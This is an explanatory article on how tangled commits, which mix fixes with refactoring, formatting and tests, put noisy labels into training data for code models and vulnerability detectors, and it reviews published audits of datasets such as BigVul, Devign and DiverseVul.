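# Learning from noisy commit histories: how code models confuse functional changes with refactoring and clean-up

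## How a commit becomes a training example

Code models are machine-learning systems that work on source code. Some classify code, for instance by flagging functions that probably contain a fault. Others write it, from one-line completions to whole repairs. Both kinds need examples to learn from, and the histories that software projects already keep are a large, cheap source. Each entry holds a piece of code before and after a change, usually with a sentence from the programmer explaining why it was made. The programmers have in effect annotated their own work, so nobody has to pay annotators.

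Developers make commits to save their work, not to annotate it. A commit titled "fix crash" may also rename variables, re-indent a file and add a test, without marking which lines serve which purpose. A model trained on such commits can learn to treat renaming as part of a fix. Researchers have spent more than a decade measuring how often commits mix purposes and trying to separate the changes.

### What version control records

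A repository is a project's folder together with the stored history of its files. Programmers add to that history by making commits. GitHub, a company that hosts repositories, defines a commit in its glossary as an individual change to a file or set of files. Each commit has a unique identifier, an author, a time and usually a commit message that briefly describes the change.

Git stores snapshots of a project rather than changes, so seeing a change requires comparing two snapshots. The comparison produces a diff, which lists the lines that the later version removes and adds. An edited line appears twice, in its old form and its new one. The GNU diff manual calls the groups of differing lines between stretches common to both versions "hunks". Hunks group lines by position rather than purpose, so one hunk can contain unrelated edits, and a single repair can span several hunks.

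Two other records can accompany a commit. An issue is an entry in a project's public to-do list, such as a bug report, feature request or question. A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the project, which its maintainers discuss and then accept or reject. Programmers can link a pull request or commit to an issue by writing a keyword and the issue's number. GitHub's *Linking a pull request to an issue* lists nine keywords, all forms of "close", "fix" and "resolve". For example, "Fixes #10" closes issue 10 once the change reaches the project's main line of development. An issue tied to a change in this way is called a linked issue, and it need not be a bug.

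### What commits are for

Swanson divided software maintenance into three kinds: corrective work repairs faults, adaptive work adjusts a program to a new environment, and perfective work improves it. *On the Use of Commit Messages for Corrective Software Maintenance* (Islam and Zacchiroli, 2026), a survey of 97 papers, starts from this division, but dataset builders mostly need finer categories.

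A bug fix corrects behaviour that did not work as intended. A security patch fixes a bug that an attacker could exploit, though the edit may look the same as any other bug fix. A feature adds behaviour or changes what the program is meant to do. The difference between a fix and a feature therefore depends on what the programmer intended, which may not be clear from the code alone. Refactoring, as Fowler (2004) defines it in *Definition Of Refactoring*, restructures software "without changing its observable behavior" to make it easier to understand and modify. Style clean-up also leaves behaviour unchanged, but it only alters formatting such as line breaks, indentation and spacing.

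Many programmers now record a commit's purpose themselves. Under the Conventional Commits convention, they begin each message with a type such as "feat", "fix", "refactor", "style" or "test". *CommitSuite* (2026), a benchmark for classifying commits, uses ten such types with a one-line definition for each. Coding agents also use the convention. In a sample of 790 commits from projects that use such agents, *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that 513 followed it, and two authors had to classify the other 277 by hand.

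The convention allows only one type per commit, so tidier messages do not solve the problem of mixed purposes. *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* (2026) gives the example of a commit that fixes a bug and changes the project's automated build checks. The developer must choose "fix" or "ci", so the type records only one of the two changes. The types also overlap because some name a purpose ("fix") and others name the thing that changed ("test"), so a repair to a broken test could be labelled as either.

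### A constructed commit

The commit below is a constructed example. Its message is "Fix crash on empty list". Lines that begin with a minus sign were removed, lines that begin with a plus sign were added, and the rest are unchanged.

```diff
stats.py

 def mean(values):
+    if not values:
+        return None
     return sum(values) / len(values)

 def clip(values, limit):
-    tmp = [v for v in values if v <= limit]
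-    dropped = len(values) - len(tmp)
-    return tmp, dropped
+    kept = [v for v in values if v <= limit]
+    dropped = len(values) - len(kept)
+    return kept, dropped

 def report(values, title):
-    print_table(title, len(values), sum(values), sep=" | ")
+    print_table(
+        title,
+        len(values),
+        sum(values),
+        sep=" | ",
+    )

test_stats.py (new file)

+from stats import mean
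+
+
+def test_mean_of_empty_list():
+    assert mean([]) is None
```

The old `mean` divided by the length of the list, so an empty list caused a division by zero. Two added lines guard against this. Six lines rename a variable in `clip` from `tmp` to `kept` (three old lines, three new). Seven lines spread one long call in `report` over several rows. Five lines, two of them blank, add a new test. In total, the commit changes 20 lines in four hunks. It touches three existing functions, of which only `mean` was faulty.

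It is a tangled commit, one that mixes changes made for different purposes, though a mild case. Any reviewer would wave it through.

### One label for the whole commit

The simplest way to learn from this commit is to give it a single label, "fix" or "not a fix", and train a classifier on many commits labeled this way. The label "fix" is correct for this commit as a whole, but only 2 of the 20 changed lines that the classifier receives under that label are part of the fix.

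Each of the usual ways to label a commit rests on an assumption. Searching commit messages for keywords takes the least effort. In *Labelling Bug-Fixing Commits with Local Open-Weight Language Models*, König, Goldenits and colleagues (2026) tested a typical list of "fix", "bug", "fixup", "fail" and "correct", matched after reducing each word to its stem. The assumption is that programmers use these words when they repair something and not otherwise. The constructed commit matches the list. The same edits would not match if they were titled "Handle empty list in mean", and a commit titled "Fix indentation" would match without repairing anything. On a corpus with hand-checked labels, the list found fewer than half of the real fixes.

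A linked bug report is evidence that somebody saw a fault, but using these links to label commits assumes that programmers link their fixes and that the issues have the right type. *Think Harder and Don't Overlook Your Options* (2026) notes that programmers often forget the link or add it inconsistently. If a dataset treats every commit without a linked bug report as a non-fix, any fix whose link was forgotten becomes a negative example. König and colleagues point to an earlier manual study of more than seven thousand issue reports in which a large fraction of the "bugs" were requests for features, refactorings and other work that did not correct a fault. A keyword search will also count a commit as a bug fix if a programmer finishes a requested feature and closes its issue with GitHub's phrase "Fixes #10".

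Researchers collecting security patches usually start from advisories, which are public notices that describe a vulnerability and often link to the commit that fixed it. They assume that the linked commit contains the whole fix and no other changes. They also assume that commits without an advisory fixed no vulnerabilities, although some projects fix vulnerabilities quietly to avoid alerting attackers.

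More recently, researchers have had language models read the message and the diff together. The labels then no longer depend on habits of wording and linking, but researchers must decide explicitly how to treat mixed commits, which the older sources left implicit. König and colleagues instruct their models to judge a commit by its primary purpose. In *PROBE*, a benchmark of bugs for coding agents to find, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) count a commit as a fix if it corrects any runtime behaviour, whatever else it contains. If the constructed commit were titled "Tidy up stats module", it would probably not be a fix under the first rule, since 13 of its lines are tidying and 2 are repair, but it would still be one under the second.

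Each rule suits its purpose. König and colleagues need to avoid false "fixes" because they use the labels to seed a search for the earlier commits that introduced the faults. Paina and colleagues are more concerned about missing bugs, since they want to find every one that maintainers repaired. In a second step, they use a model to extract each separate bug from a commit, along with the hunks relevant to its repair. This produced 4,763 candidate bugs from 4,296 bug-fixing commits.

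### A label handed down to functions and lines

A fault detector has to judge code without a commit around it, so dataset builders create its training examples by giving the commit's label to each piece of code the commit touched. Herzig and Zeller's *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* describes how this works for files. A developer commits a bug fix, a feature and a clean-up together. The message mentions the bug, so the commit counts as a fix, and every file in it counts as having had a bug.

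The same inheritance works for functions. The builder takes each function that the fix changed, labels the old version faulty and the new version clean, and adds both to the training set. From the constructed commit this yields three "faulty" functions: `mean`, `clip` and `report`. One label of the three is right. (The test is new, so it has no old version to label.)

Labeling single lines instead of larger units is not more accurate if the builder derives the labels from the same mixed diff. In this case, marking as faulty only the lines that the fix removed does worse than the coarser label. The commit removes four lines, three because of the renaming and one because of the reformatting, and none of them contained the fault. The repair itself only adds lines.

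### A message paired with an edit

Models that write code can learn from a commit without any "fix" label. The commit message serves as the instruction, the old code as the input, and the new code as the answer to produce. Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a large training set this way in *OCTOPACK*. Training raises the probability of the whole answer, so the model learns to imitate every line of the new version. In `stats.py`, the commit changes 15 lines, two of which address the crash described in the message. The other 13 train the model to rename and reformat code in response to a request about a crash.

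Muennighoff and colleagues filtered for commit messages that read like instructions. They discarded every commit that affected more than one file, to make sure that messages were specific. For their fine-tuning set, they kept only messages of several words that open with a suitable imperative verb and refer to nothing outside the commit. The constructed commit has the right kind of message but would be discarded because it touches two files. If its author had committed the test separately, the rest would pass the single-file rule with all of its renaming and reformatting, because the rule doesn't exclude commits that mix different kinds of change within one file. The rule also tends to exclude work by programmers who commit a fix and its test together.

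### Noise for one task, signal for another

Whether those test lines are a loss depends on what the model is for. In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) had volunteers sort the changed lines of bug-fixing commits into six kinds: bug fix, whitespace, documentation, refactoring, test and unrelated improvement. Under that scheme, the constructed commit has 2 bug-fix, 6 refactoring, 7 whitespace and 5 test lines. Herbold and colleagues distinguished "benign" from "problematic" tangling by how the data will be used, and noted that adding a test with a fix is good practice.

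The five test lines are noise for a fault detector, because they contain no fault and were not in the code when it was faulty. They are useful for a model that writes patches, and in this case they hold information that the commit message lacks. "Fix crash on empty list" doesn't specify whether the mean of an empty list should be zero, `None`, or an error with a clearer message, but the test does. Bug collections such as Defects4J include a bug only if its fix came with a test that fails on the old code.

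The usefulness of the other lines also depends on the task. The renaming and reformatting do no harm to a tool that only has to name the faulty file, because `stats.py` did contain the fault. The renaming is useless to a model that writes patches for crashes, but it would be a good example for one that suggests clearer variable names.

A functional change alters what the program does. An incidental change does not serve the purpose stated in the commit's label. A change can be both, such as a new feature added in a bug-fixing commit.

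Label noise occurs when a training example's label differs from the true one, as with the "faulty" labels on `clip` and `report`. It can produce a spurious correlation, which is a statistical link between a feature and a label that does not reflect what makes the label true. In the training set, the old `clip` is labelled faulty and the new `clip` clean, although they differ only in that `tmp` was renamed `kept`. One such pair does little harm, but if programmers often tidy names while fixing bugs, `tmp` will appear more often in functions labelled "faulty", and a classifier can lower its training error by treating the name as evidence of a fault.

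## How much of a bug-fix commit fixes the bug

In the constructed commit, 2 of the 20 changed lines repair the fault. Real bug-fix commits usually contain a smaller share of unrelated changes, but published estimates of that share vary widely. Some researchers counted commits, while others counted files or lines, and they disagreed about whether a commit containing both a fix and a test counts as mixed. Most studied Java projects, before programmers began delegating work to coding agents.

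### Counting whole commits

Herzig and Zeller introduced the term "tangled change" to the study of version histories in 2013. They examined more than 7,000 commits from five open-source Java projects. They used only commits that referred to a resolved issue, because an outsider can rarely tell what a change is for without a document describing it. They called a commit tangled only when they had no doubt that it addressed several issues or included extra work such as clean-up, and they were equally strict about calling a commit untangled.

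Of 3,047 bug fixes, Herzig and Zeller classified 298 as tangled and 251 as clean, and left 2,498 undecided because they met the standard for neither. The paper's abstract gives a tangling rate of up to 15%, while its results table ranges from 7% to 20% across projects. These rates treat every undecided commit as clean, so they are lower bounds. Among the bug fixes they could decide, 54% were tangled, but that figure is probably unreliable too, because a message that names two issues is enough to show that a commit is tangled, whereas showing that it is clean requires understanding the whole commit.

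Many models that predict faults in files start from a count of the bug fixes that touched each file. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2016), in *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models*, studied how much tangling distorts that count. They reused the five projects and hand-made labels from the earlier study, so their estimate that 7% to 20% of bug fixes are tangled does not independently confirm the earlier range. After splitting the tangled commits with an algorithm and recounting, they found that on average at least 16.6% of source files had the wrong number of bug reports attached. This figure depends on the algorithm, which sorted about four in five changes correctly when tested on artificial mixtures of two commits.

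Untangling made no significant difference to models that classify files as having at least one bug or none, but it made models that predict how many bugs a file has between 5% and 200% more accurate. It probably had little effect on the classifiers because it moved few files from one class to the other. Herzig and Zeller had found that only 1.5% to 7.1% of the files with a bug on record had none left after untangling, and a file whose count drops from four to three is still classified as buggy. Part of the counting models' improvement may come from cleaner test data rather than better learning, because the researchers tested each model on the same kind of data it had learned from.

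The result for yes-or-no labels is reassuring only for detectors that classify whole files. A detector that classifies single functions would still learn from wrong labels like those on `clip` and `report`.

### Counting lines

Herbold and colleagues measured how much of each commit was mixed, rather than counting how many commits were tangled. They started with bug fixes from 28 Java projects that earlier researchers had checked by hand, so commits mislabelled as fixes should not distort the result. Four people independently labelled every changed line, and a label counted only if at least three agreed. The dataset covers 2,328 bugs, 3,498 commits and 289,904 changed lines. It excludes commits that fixed more than one bug, because a "bug fix" label would not show which bug a line belonged to.

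The table gives the share of lines with each label. Production code here means the program's own Java files, excluding tests and examples.

| Agreed label | All changed lines | Production code |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| Test | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Documentation | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| Whitespace | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Refactoring | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Unrelated improvement | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| No agreed label | 14.9% | 17.4% |

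Tests make up the largest share of the changes, and a dataset builder can remove most of them by file path. About half of the commits also touch the formatting (47%) or documentation (49%) of production code, but these changes are usually small.

The abstract gives an estimate that 17% to 32% of all changes in bug-fixing commits fix the bug, as do 66% to 87% of the changes to production code. The body of the paper gives higher ranges, 22% to 38% and 69% to 93%. These estimates describe a typical commit, while the table pools the lines of all commits. In the median commit, 25% of all changed lines and 75% of changed production lines are part of the fix. The pooled share for production code is only 49% because some large commits contain many lines that aren't part of the fix.

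The 75% figure better describes training data in which every commit has equal weight. When a model learns to reproduce every changed line, the 49% figure is closer, because a commit with a thousand lines of clean-up then counts for far more than a two-line repair.

An older experiment, which ran code instead of reading it, gave a similar result. Herzig and Zeller report that Dallmeier (2010) reduced the bug fixes of two open-source projects to the changes that were enough to make the tests pass. On average, only 50% of the changed statements were responsible for the fix.

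Even careful readers disagree about how to label some lines. Herbold and colleagues report in their abstract that about 11% of lines were hard to label. Their detailed results show that the volunteers could not agree whether a line belonged to the fix for 8.9% of all lines and 14.3% of production lines. Careless mistakes explain little of this disagreement. Herbold and colleagues estimated, from cases where one person disagreed with the other three, that each person mislabelled about 9% of production lines by accident. At that rate, about 850 production lines should have received two mistaken "bug fix" votes, but 12,837 disputed lines had two "bug fix" votes. The volunteers mostly disagreed over whether a line was part of the fix, a refactoring or an unrelated improvement. Roughly one production line in seven therefore has no agreed correct label that could be used to check a training label.

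### One commit, many percentages

The share of the constructed commit that fixes the bug varies widely with how it is measured. The fix accounts for 2 of the 20 changed lines (10%), 2 of 15 (13%) without the test file, and 2 of 8 (25%) without the reformatting as well. One of the three changed functions was faulty. The fix is in one of the two changed files, or in the only one if test files are not counted. At the commit level, the whole commit counts as one tangled bug fix.

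Herbold and colleagues' widest range for noisy data is 3% to 47%, depending on what the data is used for. It gives the share of bugs whose fixes contain changes that would harm a particular use and that simple filters cannot remove.

An estimated 12% to 35% of bugs are affected by noise when the data is used to train a program that repairs bugs. Refactoring and unrelated improvements count as noise here, but changes to tests, comments and whitespace do not because they are easy to filter out. The constructed commit would be noisy because it renames a variable in `clip`.

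For locating the faulty file, which tidying inside that file does not disturb, the estimate falls to between 9% and 23% of bugs.

Defect prediction, which forecasts where faults will appear, has the widest range, 8% to 47%. The 3% is the low end for its bug-fix labels alone. Builders of defect-prediction datasets trace the lines a fix removed back to the commits that added them. If they trace the renamed lines in `clip`, they may blame a commit that introduced no fault.

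The low ends of these ranges assume that every disputed line is part of the fix. For defect prediction, the low end also assumes that a tool can recognise every refactoring. The high ends assume that the disputed lines are unrelated improvements and that no tool recognises the refactorings. The assumption that a tool can recognise every refactoring looks too generous. Herbold and colleagues used RefactoringMiner to suggest labels to the volunteers. It marked 23,682 lines as refactoring, but the volunteers agreed that 21.6% of those were part of the bug fix, so filtering out every marked line would have removed real repairs. Herbold and colleagues used an early version, 1.0, and note that the next one may have corrected some of these errors.

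### Why published rates differ

Herbold and colleagues compare their results with earlier hand counts, including those of Nguyen and colleagues (2013), Kochhar and colleagues (2014), Tao and Kim (2015) and Mills and colleagues (2020). The rates range from 7% to 50%.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share tangled |
|---|---|---|
| Herzig and Zeller | 3,047 bug-fixing commits | at least 7% to 20%, by project |
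| Tao and Kim | 453 commits | 17% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 1,296 bug-fixing commits | 23% |
| Kochhar and colleagues | 498 file changes in bug fixes | 28% |
| Mills and colleagues | 2,311 file changes in bug fixes | 32% to 50% |

Estimates of tangling vary partly because researchers count different units. When they count commits, one unrelated edit makes the whole commit tangled, and further unrelated edits don't raise the count. When they count files, a commit that fixes one file and tidies three others adds three tangled changes out of four.

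The result also depends on what counts as a separate purpose. Herzig and Zeller apparently ignored documentation and whitespace changes, whereas tests make up 31% of the tangled changes that Mills and colleagues found. Mills and colleagues also treated all purely added code as tangled, because they wanted data for finding existing faulty files from bug reports, and the added code did not exist when the bug was reported. Under that rule, a commit containing only the two-line guard in `mean` would count as tangled. This is why Herbold and colleagues report a range.

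Herbold and colleagues tested these explanations by applying the older definitions to their own lines. With a definition close to Herzig and Zeller's, 12% to 35% of bugs had tangled fixes, a range that includes the earlier 15%. With the file-level definition of Mills and colleagues, the range was 39% to 48%, which is also consistent with the earlier result. Low and high published rates can therefore both be correct for the same kind of project. However, the 28% that Kochhar and colleagues found fell below the file-level range, although their definition was similar to that of Mills and colleagues.

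Less is known about commits that are not bug fixes. Herzig and Zeller found that at least 6% to 12% of all commits linked to issues were tangled. Tao and Kim's 17% covers commits in general, but it is unclear from their paper how they chose the sample. Two studies by Kirinuki and colleagues found 48 tangled commits out of 3,000, but they checked by hand only the 102 that an automatic rule had flagged, so nobody knows how many of the other 2,898 were tangled.

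Results from Java may not hold for other languages. Java projects usually keep tests in separate folders, so a filter on file paths removes them. Rust programmers often put unit tests in the same file as the code they check, so that filter would miss them. Whitespace changes are harmless in Java, but in Python indentation determines which statements belong to a loop or condition, so re-indenting a line can change what the program does.

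The choice of projects also limits how far the results generalize. All 28 projects in Herbold and colleagues' dataset belong to the Apache Software Foundation, which has high standards for tracking issues, and the researchers describe their sample as representative of mature Java software with well-defined development processes. A small project with no review and no tests would have fewer test lines in its fixes and possibly more stray edits. In any project that commits tests and documentation with its fixes, most of the changed lines in a bug fix probably do not repair the bug, but the exact percentages probably differ from those in this dataset.

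### Commits written by coding agents

The commits in Herbold and colleagues' dataset date from 2001 to 2019. Since then, a growing share of commits has come from coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands in a loop until a task is done. *Agentic Much?* estimates that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted agents by February 2026. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google said AI generated 75% of its new code in April 2026.

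In projects that use agents, *Agentic Much?* finds that agent-assisted commits are larger than human ones, with a median of 31 added and 7 deleted lines, compared with 11 and 5 for human commits. Larger commits have more room for mixed purposes, but their size does not prove that they are mixed. In the study's sample of Claude Code commits, 36% added features, about twice the share in an earlier study of human commits, and features tend to need more new code. Squash merging, which combines all the commits of a pull request into one, also inflates the figures, because the study has to count the combined commit as agent-assisted if an agent assisted with any of the originals.

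Comparisons of whole pull requests do not show a consistent difference:

- *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares 31,268 pull requests by agents with 6,135 by humans. The medians are 90 and 88 changed lines, and the difference is not statistically significant.
- *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) finds that human pull requests are larger. The effect is small for changed lines and large for the number of commits.
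- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that the answer depends on the agent. Claude and Devin change more lines than humans, Copilot changes fewer, and Cursor does not differ significantly.

Agents may put a similar amount of work into fewer commits, which would reconcile these results with the larger commits. The large difference in commit numbers in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* supports this explanation, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* finds only a negligible difference, so the question remains open.

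In all of these comparisons, humans and agents worked on different tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues with known human fixes, both solve the same issues, and agents' patches are twice as large as human ones, according to an earlier study that Jiang and colleagues cite. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025), which also compares agents' patches with developers' fixes for the same bugs, describes SWE-Agent's patches as verbose on tasks that needed only a simple fix and warns that developers would find them harder to evaluate and maintain. Some of the extra code may be scripts that agents write to reproduce a bug, which would be easier to filter out than changes to the program itself.

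Refactoring is harder to filter out, and agents do a lot of it. In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of RefactoringMiner on 14,998 commits that agents had made in Java projects and found refactoring in 5,789 of them. They treated 3,907 of these (26.1% of all the commits) as intentional refactoring because their messages contained certain keywords. The other 1,882 contained 36.6% of all the refactorings found. The researchers take this as a sign of tangling, in which an agent renames a variable or extracts a small function while working on something else.

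They describe this unannounced refactoring as sporadic, but their comparison group includes more than 9,000 commits with no refactoring. Among commits that contain refactoring, those without the keywords average ten refactorings each, compared with about eight for those with them.

The keywords also make the intentional group too broad. They include "fix", "add" and "change", so a Java version of the constructed commit would count as intentional refactoring because its title begins with "Fix" and it renames a variable. The 36.6% figure therefore probably understates the amount of refactoring tangled with other work. Renaming a variable is the most common refactoring in the intentional group, at 7.6% of the total, compared with 3.3% in an earlier study of human developers. OpenAI's Codex made 89% of the commits in the sample, so these results may not apply to other agents.

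None of these studies labels agents' bug fixes line by line, so there is no figure for agents to compare with the 25% that Herbold and colleagues found for humans. Dataset builders also cannot reliably avoid the problem by excluding agents' commits. Claude Code signs its commits by default, but users can turn the signature off, and *Agentic Much?* notes that Codex does not sign its commits. A collection of recent commits is therefore likely to include agents' work that is not marked as such.

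## How functions get wrongly labelled as vulnerable

A vulnerability detector is a classifier that flags code an attacker could exploit. Most published detectors judge one function at a time. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers from leading conferences and journals and found that 88% defined the task this way. These detectors learn from thousands of labelled functions, and most of the labels come from security patches.

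### The usual recipe

Known vulnerabilities are publicly recorded, each under a CVE number that identifies it in a shared catalogue. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds a description and links, some of which lead to the commit that fixed the flaw. *MegaVul* (2024), a dataset of C and C++ code, starts from these links. Like most vulnerability datasets, it then labels functions by the method used for bug fixes, counting the old version of every function changed in the commit as vulnerable and the new version as safe.

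Many dataset builders also label as safe the functions in the same files that the commit did not change. In *DIVERSEVUL*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) applied the procedure to 7,514 commits from 797 projects and obtained 18,945 vulnerable functions and 330,492 safe ones.

Two older datasets, BigVul and Devign, matter most in this literature, and each was used in 36 of the 81 surveyed papers. BigVul takes its commits from links in CVE records. Devign searched commit messages for security keywords, and three security researchers then reviewed the commits by hand, which took about 600 hours. They reviewed only the commits, and Devign labelled every function in an approved commit as vulnerable.

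### Where each step goes wrong

Searches for vulnerability-fixing commits also return commits that fixed no vulnerability. *CLEANVUL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a commit that a keyword search picked up because of the word "attack", although it changed the rules for attacking peaceful towns in a computer game. Mistakes also occur when vulnerability reports are linked to commits. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) found that BigVul's builders had wrongly traced most of the reports for Google's Chromium browser, whose code is not natively hosted on GitHub. Chromium supplies 36% of BigVul's vulnerable functions.

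Labelling every function changed in a security fix as vulnerable includes code that was never at fault. Some of these functions had to change because of the fix. Suppose a programmer gives a function a new size parameter to repair a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a reserved block of memory. Every function that calls it must now pass the size, so this method labels all the callers vulnerable. Other edits have nothing to do with the fix. In 4% of the DiverseVul labels that Chen and colleagues checked, the commit had changed only whitespace in the function. Their duplicate filter compared exact text, so it treated a re-indented function as a new one.

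Labelling the old version vulnerable presumes that the flaw is in the function that the patch changed. Risse and colleagues report that, in *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities* (2024), Li, Li and colleagues found that about a quarter of vulnerabilities take effect in a different function from the one patched. A flaw takes effect where, for example, the program writes out of bounds. Other flaws have no single location. *Toward Improved Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detection* (2024) gives the example of CVE-2014-3647, which took two patches and which a developer can understand only by seeing all of the several functions involved.

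Labelling a patched function safe assumes that nobody will find another flaw in it. In *Beyond the Diff*, Ouchebara and Dupont (2026) paired vulnerable C and C++ functions with their fixed versions, and 9% of the fixed versions later needed another security patch. Functions that a patch leaves unchanged can also be wrongly labelled safe. Croft and colleagues found a few identical functions with opposite labels in BigVul, because one patch had left a function unchanged and a later patch fixed it. Manual audits have mostly checked only the "vulnerable" labels, so their reported error rates exclude these mistakes.

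### Checking the labels by hand

Croft and colleagues sampled 70 functions labelled vulnerable from each of several datasets. Two reviewers read the fixing commit, any description of the vulnerability and the whole function, then judged whether the changed lines were relevant to the reported flaw. They did not check whether an attacker could exploit the flaw, and they counted ambiguous cases as correct. By this lenient standard, the labels were correct for 80% of the functions sampled from Devign, 54.3% from BigVul and 28.6% from D2A, whose labels came from the warnings of an automatic code checker.

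Chen and colleagues checked the labels of 50 functions from DiverseVul and 50 from a pool of three older datasets, BigVul, CVEFixes and CrossVul. They counted a label as correct only if the vulnerability was entirely within that function. They found 60% of DiverseVul's labels correct, compared with 36% for the pool and 25% for BigVul alone.

In the largest of the three audits, Risse and colleagues took 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reading the commits and CVE reports. They called a function vulnerable if it was the source of the flaw. Where a missing check could have gone into either a function or its caller, they counted the function as vulnerable and not the caller. They agreed on 82% of the functions and settled the rest by discussion. They judged that 39 of the 100 BigVul functions were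 actually vulnerable, along with 47 of the 100 from Devign and 65 of the 100 from DiverseVul.

They also recorded why each wrong label was wrong:

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Commit fixed no vulnerability | Structural change that followed from the fix | Unrelated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 61 | 13 (21%) | 29 (48%) | 19 (31%) |
| Devign | 50 | 27 (54%) | 19 (38%) | 4 (8%) |
| DiverseVul | 35 | 1 (3%) | 23 (66%) | 11 (31%) |

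Structural changes caused 71 of the 146 errors, about twice as many as unrelated changes. This limits how much untangling can improve these datasets. When a caller changes to pass a new size parameter, that change supports the security fix. Even a tool that perfectly separated the fix from everything else would therefore group the caller with the fix, and the labelling recipe would still mark the caller as vulnerable.

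A correct label can also be impossible to infer from the function alone. Risse and colleagues found that none of the 151 truly vulnerable functions could be recognised as vulnerable without seeing other code. In one of their examples, which resembles `mean` in the constructed commit, a function divides by its argument `num_splits` and crashes if that argument is zero. The crash is a vulnerability only if some caller can pass zero, and the callers are not in the training example. Published detectors still score well on these datasets, and so did a simple model given only word counts.

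### Why audits of the same dataset differ

A fourth audit, in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024), gave an even lower figure for Devign. Three people voted on 50 of its functions and found only 24% of the labels correct. Three members of this team had described Devign's labels as high quality a year earlier, when they worked on DiverseVul. The table gives the share of "vulnerable" labels that each team accepted.

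| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 80% | – | 47% | 24% |
| BigVul | 54% | 25% | 39% | – |
| DiverseVul | – | 60% | 65% | – |

Most of the difference comes from how each team defined "vulnerable". Croft and colleagues counted a function as vulnerable if it called a vulnerable function or contained only part of a flaw. Risse and colleagues did not count callers. Chen and colleagues counted neither, and Ding and colleagues followed the same rules as Chen and colleagues.

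For Devign, the teams also disagreed about the commits. Risse and colleagues judged 27 of 100 labels wrong because the commit fixed no vulnerability, while Croft and colleagues judged only 5 of 70 wrong for this reason. This accounts for about 20 of the 33 percentage points between the two teams' results. Devign has no CVE numbers, so a reviewer has to decide from the commit and the code whether a crash was a security problem. A reviewer who asks only whether the edit is relevant to the commit message will accept more commits. Croft and colleagues write that they checked only functions labelled vulnerable, so Risse and colleagues appear to have misread them in suggesting that the results also differ because the earlier team checked "safe" labels.

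Small samples add to the spread in these estimates. The 25% for BigVul comes from BigVul's share of a pooled sample, and the published percentages are consistent with 8 correct labels out of 32. A 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 13% to 42%, which includes the 39% that Risse and colleagues found. But the gap between 80% and 24% for Devign is far too wide to be due to chance.

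Some dataset builders report much lower error rates because they filtered first. *On the Use of Fine-grained Vulnerable Code Statements for Software Vulnerability Assessment* (2022) reports a manual check in which only 9% of the selected functions were not vulnerable. The researchers had already dropped very large commits, functions with only cosmetic edits, and functions to which the fix only added lines. They dropped the last group because added lines do not show where the old code was wrong. If the constructed commit were a security patch, this filter would discard `mean`, whose fix only adds two lines, and keep `clip`, in which the programmer only renamed a variable. Fixes that only insert code are common. Ouchebara and Dupont found them for 32.6% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions in their dataset.

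*VulValidate* (2026) replaces the human reader with an AI agent that looks for executable evidence of a defect in C and C++ functions from three datasets. Two of its authors reviewed 281 of the labels that the agent had changed from vulnerable to non-vulnerable, without seeing its decisions, and agreed with the agent on 272. The paper again uses a different definition, counting a function as confirmed if the evidence places a defect in the old version, even if this is not the defect in the CVE record and no attacker could reach it. The agent ran only once per function, so nobody knows how often a second run would give the same answer.

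An accuracy figure for one of these datasets therefore means little without the rule used to judge the labels. But of the four teams in the table, only Croft and colleagues confirmed more than half of the "vulnerable" labels they checked in BigVul or Devign.

### What a detector does with the wrong labels

Croft and colleagues trained LineVul, then one of the best vulnerability detectors, on each dataset with its original labels. They tested it on the functions they had checked by hand, scoring it against both the original labels and the corrected ones. With the corrected labels, precision, the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable, fell by 29% on Devign, 50% on BigVul and 80% on D2A.

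Much of this drop follows from changing the labels. Every function in the test was originally labelled "vulnerable", so precision started at 100% and had to fall once some of the labels changed. The label error rates in the samples were 20%, 46% and 71%. If LineVul had learned what vulnerabilities look like, it would have flagged truly vulnerable functions at a higher rate than mislabelled ones, and its precision would have fallen by less than those error rates. Instead, precision fell by slightly more, which means LineVul flagged mislabelled functions at a rate at least as high as truly vulnerable ones.

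### Keeping what one change or one description can confirm

Careful manual labelling is accurate, but it does not scale. Ding and colleagues found that 94% of labels were correct in SVEN, a hand-checked dataset, but it contains only 803 vulnerable functions from nine classes of weakness. For their own dataset, PrimeVul, they looked for automatic rules that would come close to that accuracy.

They merged the commits of BigVul, CrossVul, CVEFixes and DiverseVul, and left out Devign because so many of its commits had nothing to do with security. They stripped spaces, tabs and line breaks from each changed function and compared the versions before and after the commit. If the two were identical, they dropped the function as unchanged. The same comparison removed duplicates across the whole collection. A function then counted as vulnerable if it passed either of two tests:

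- **One function:** it is the only function that the security commit changed.
- **Advisory text:** the NVD description names the function, or it names the file and the commit changed no other function in that file.

The fixed versions of these functions became safe examples, as did the functions that the same commits left unchanged. Changed functions that passed neither test were left out, and a commit with no passing function contributed no examples.

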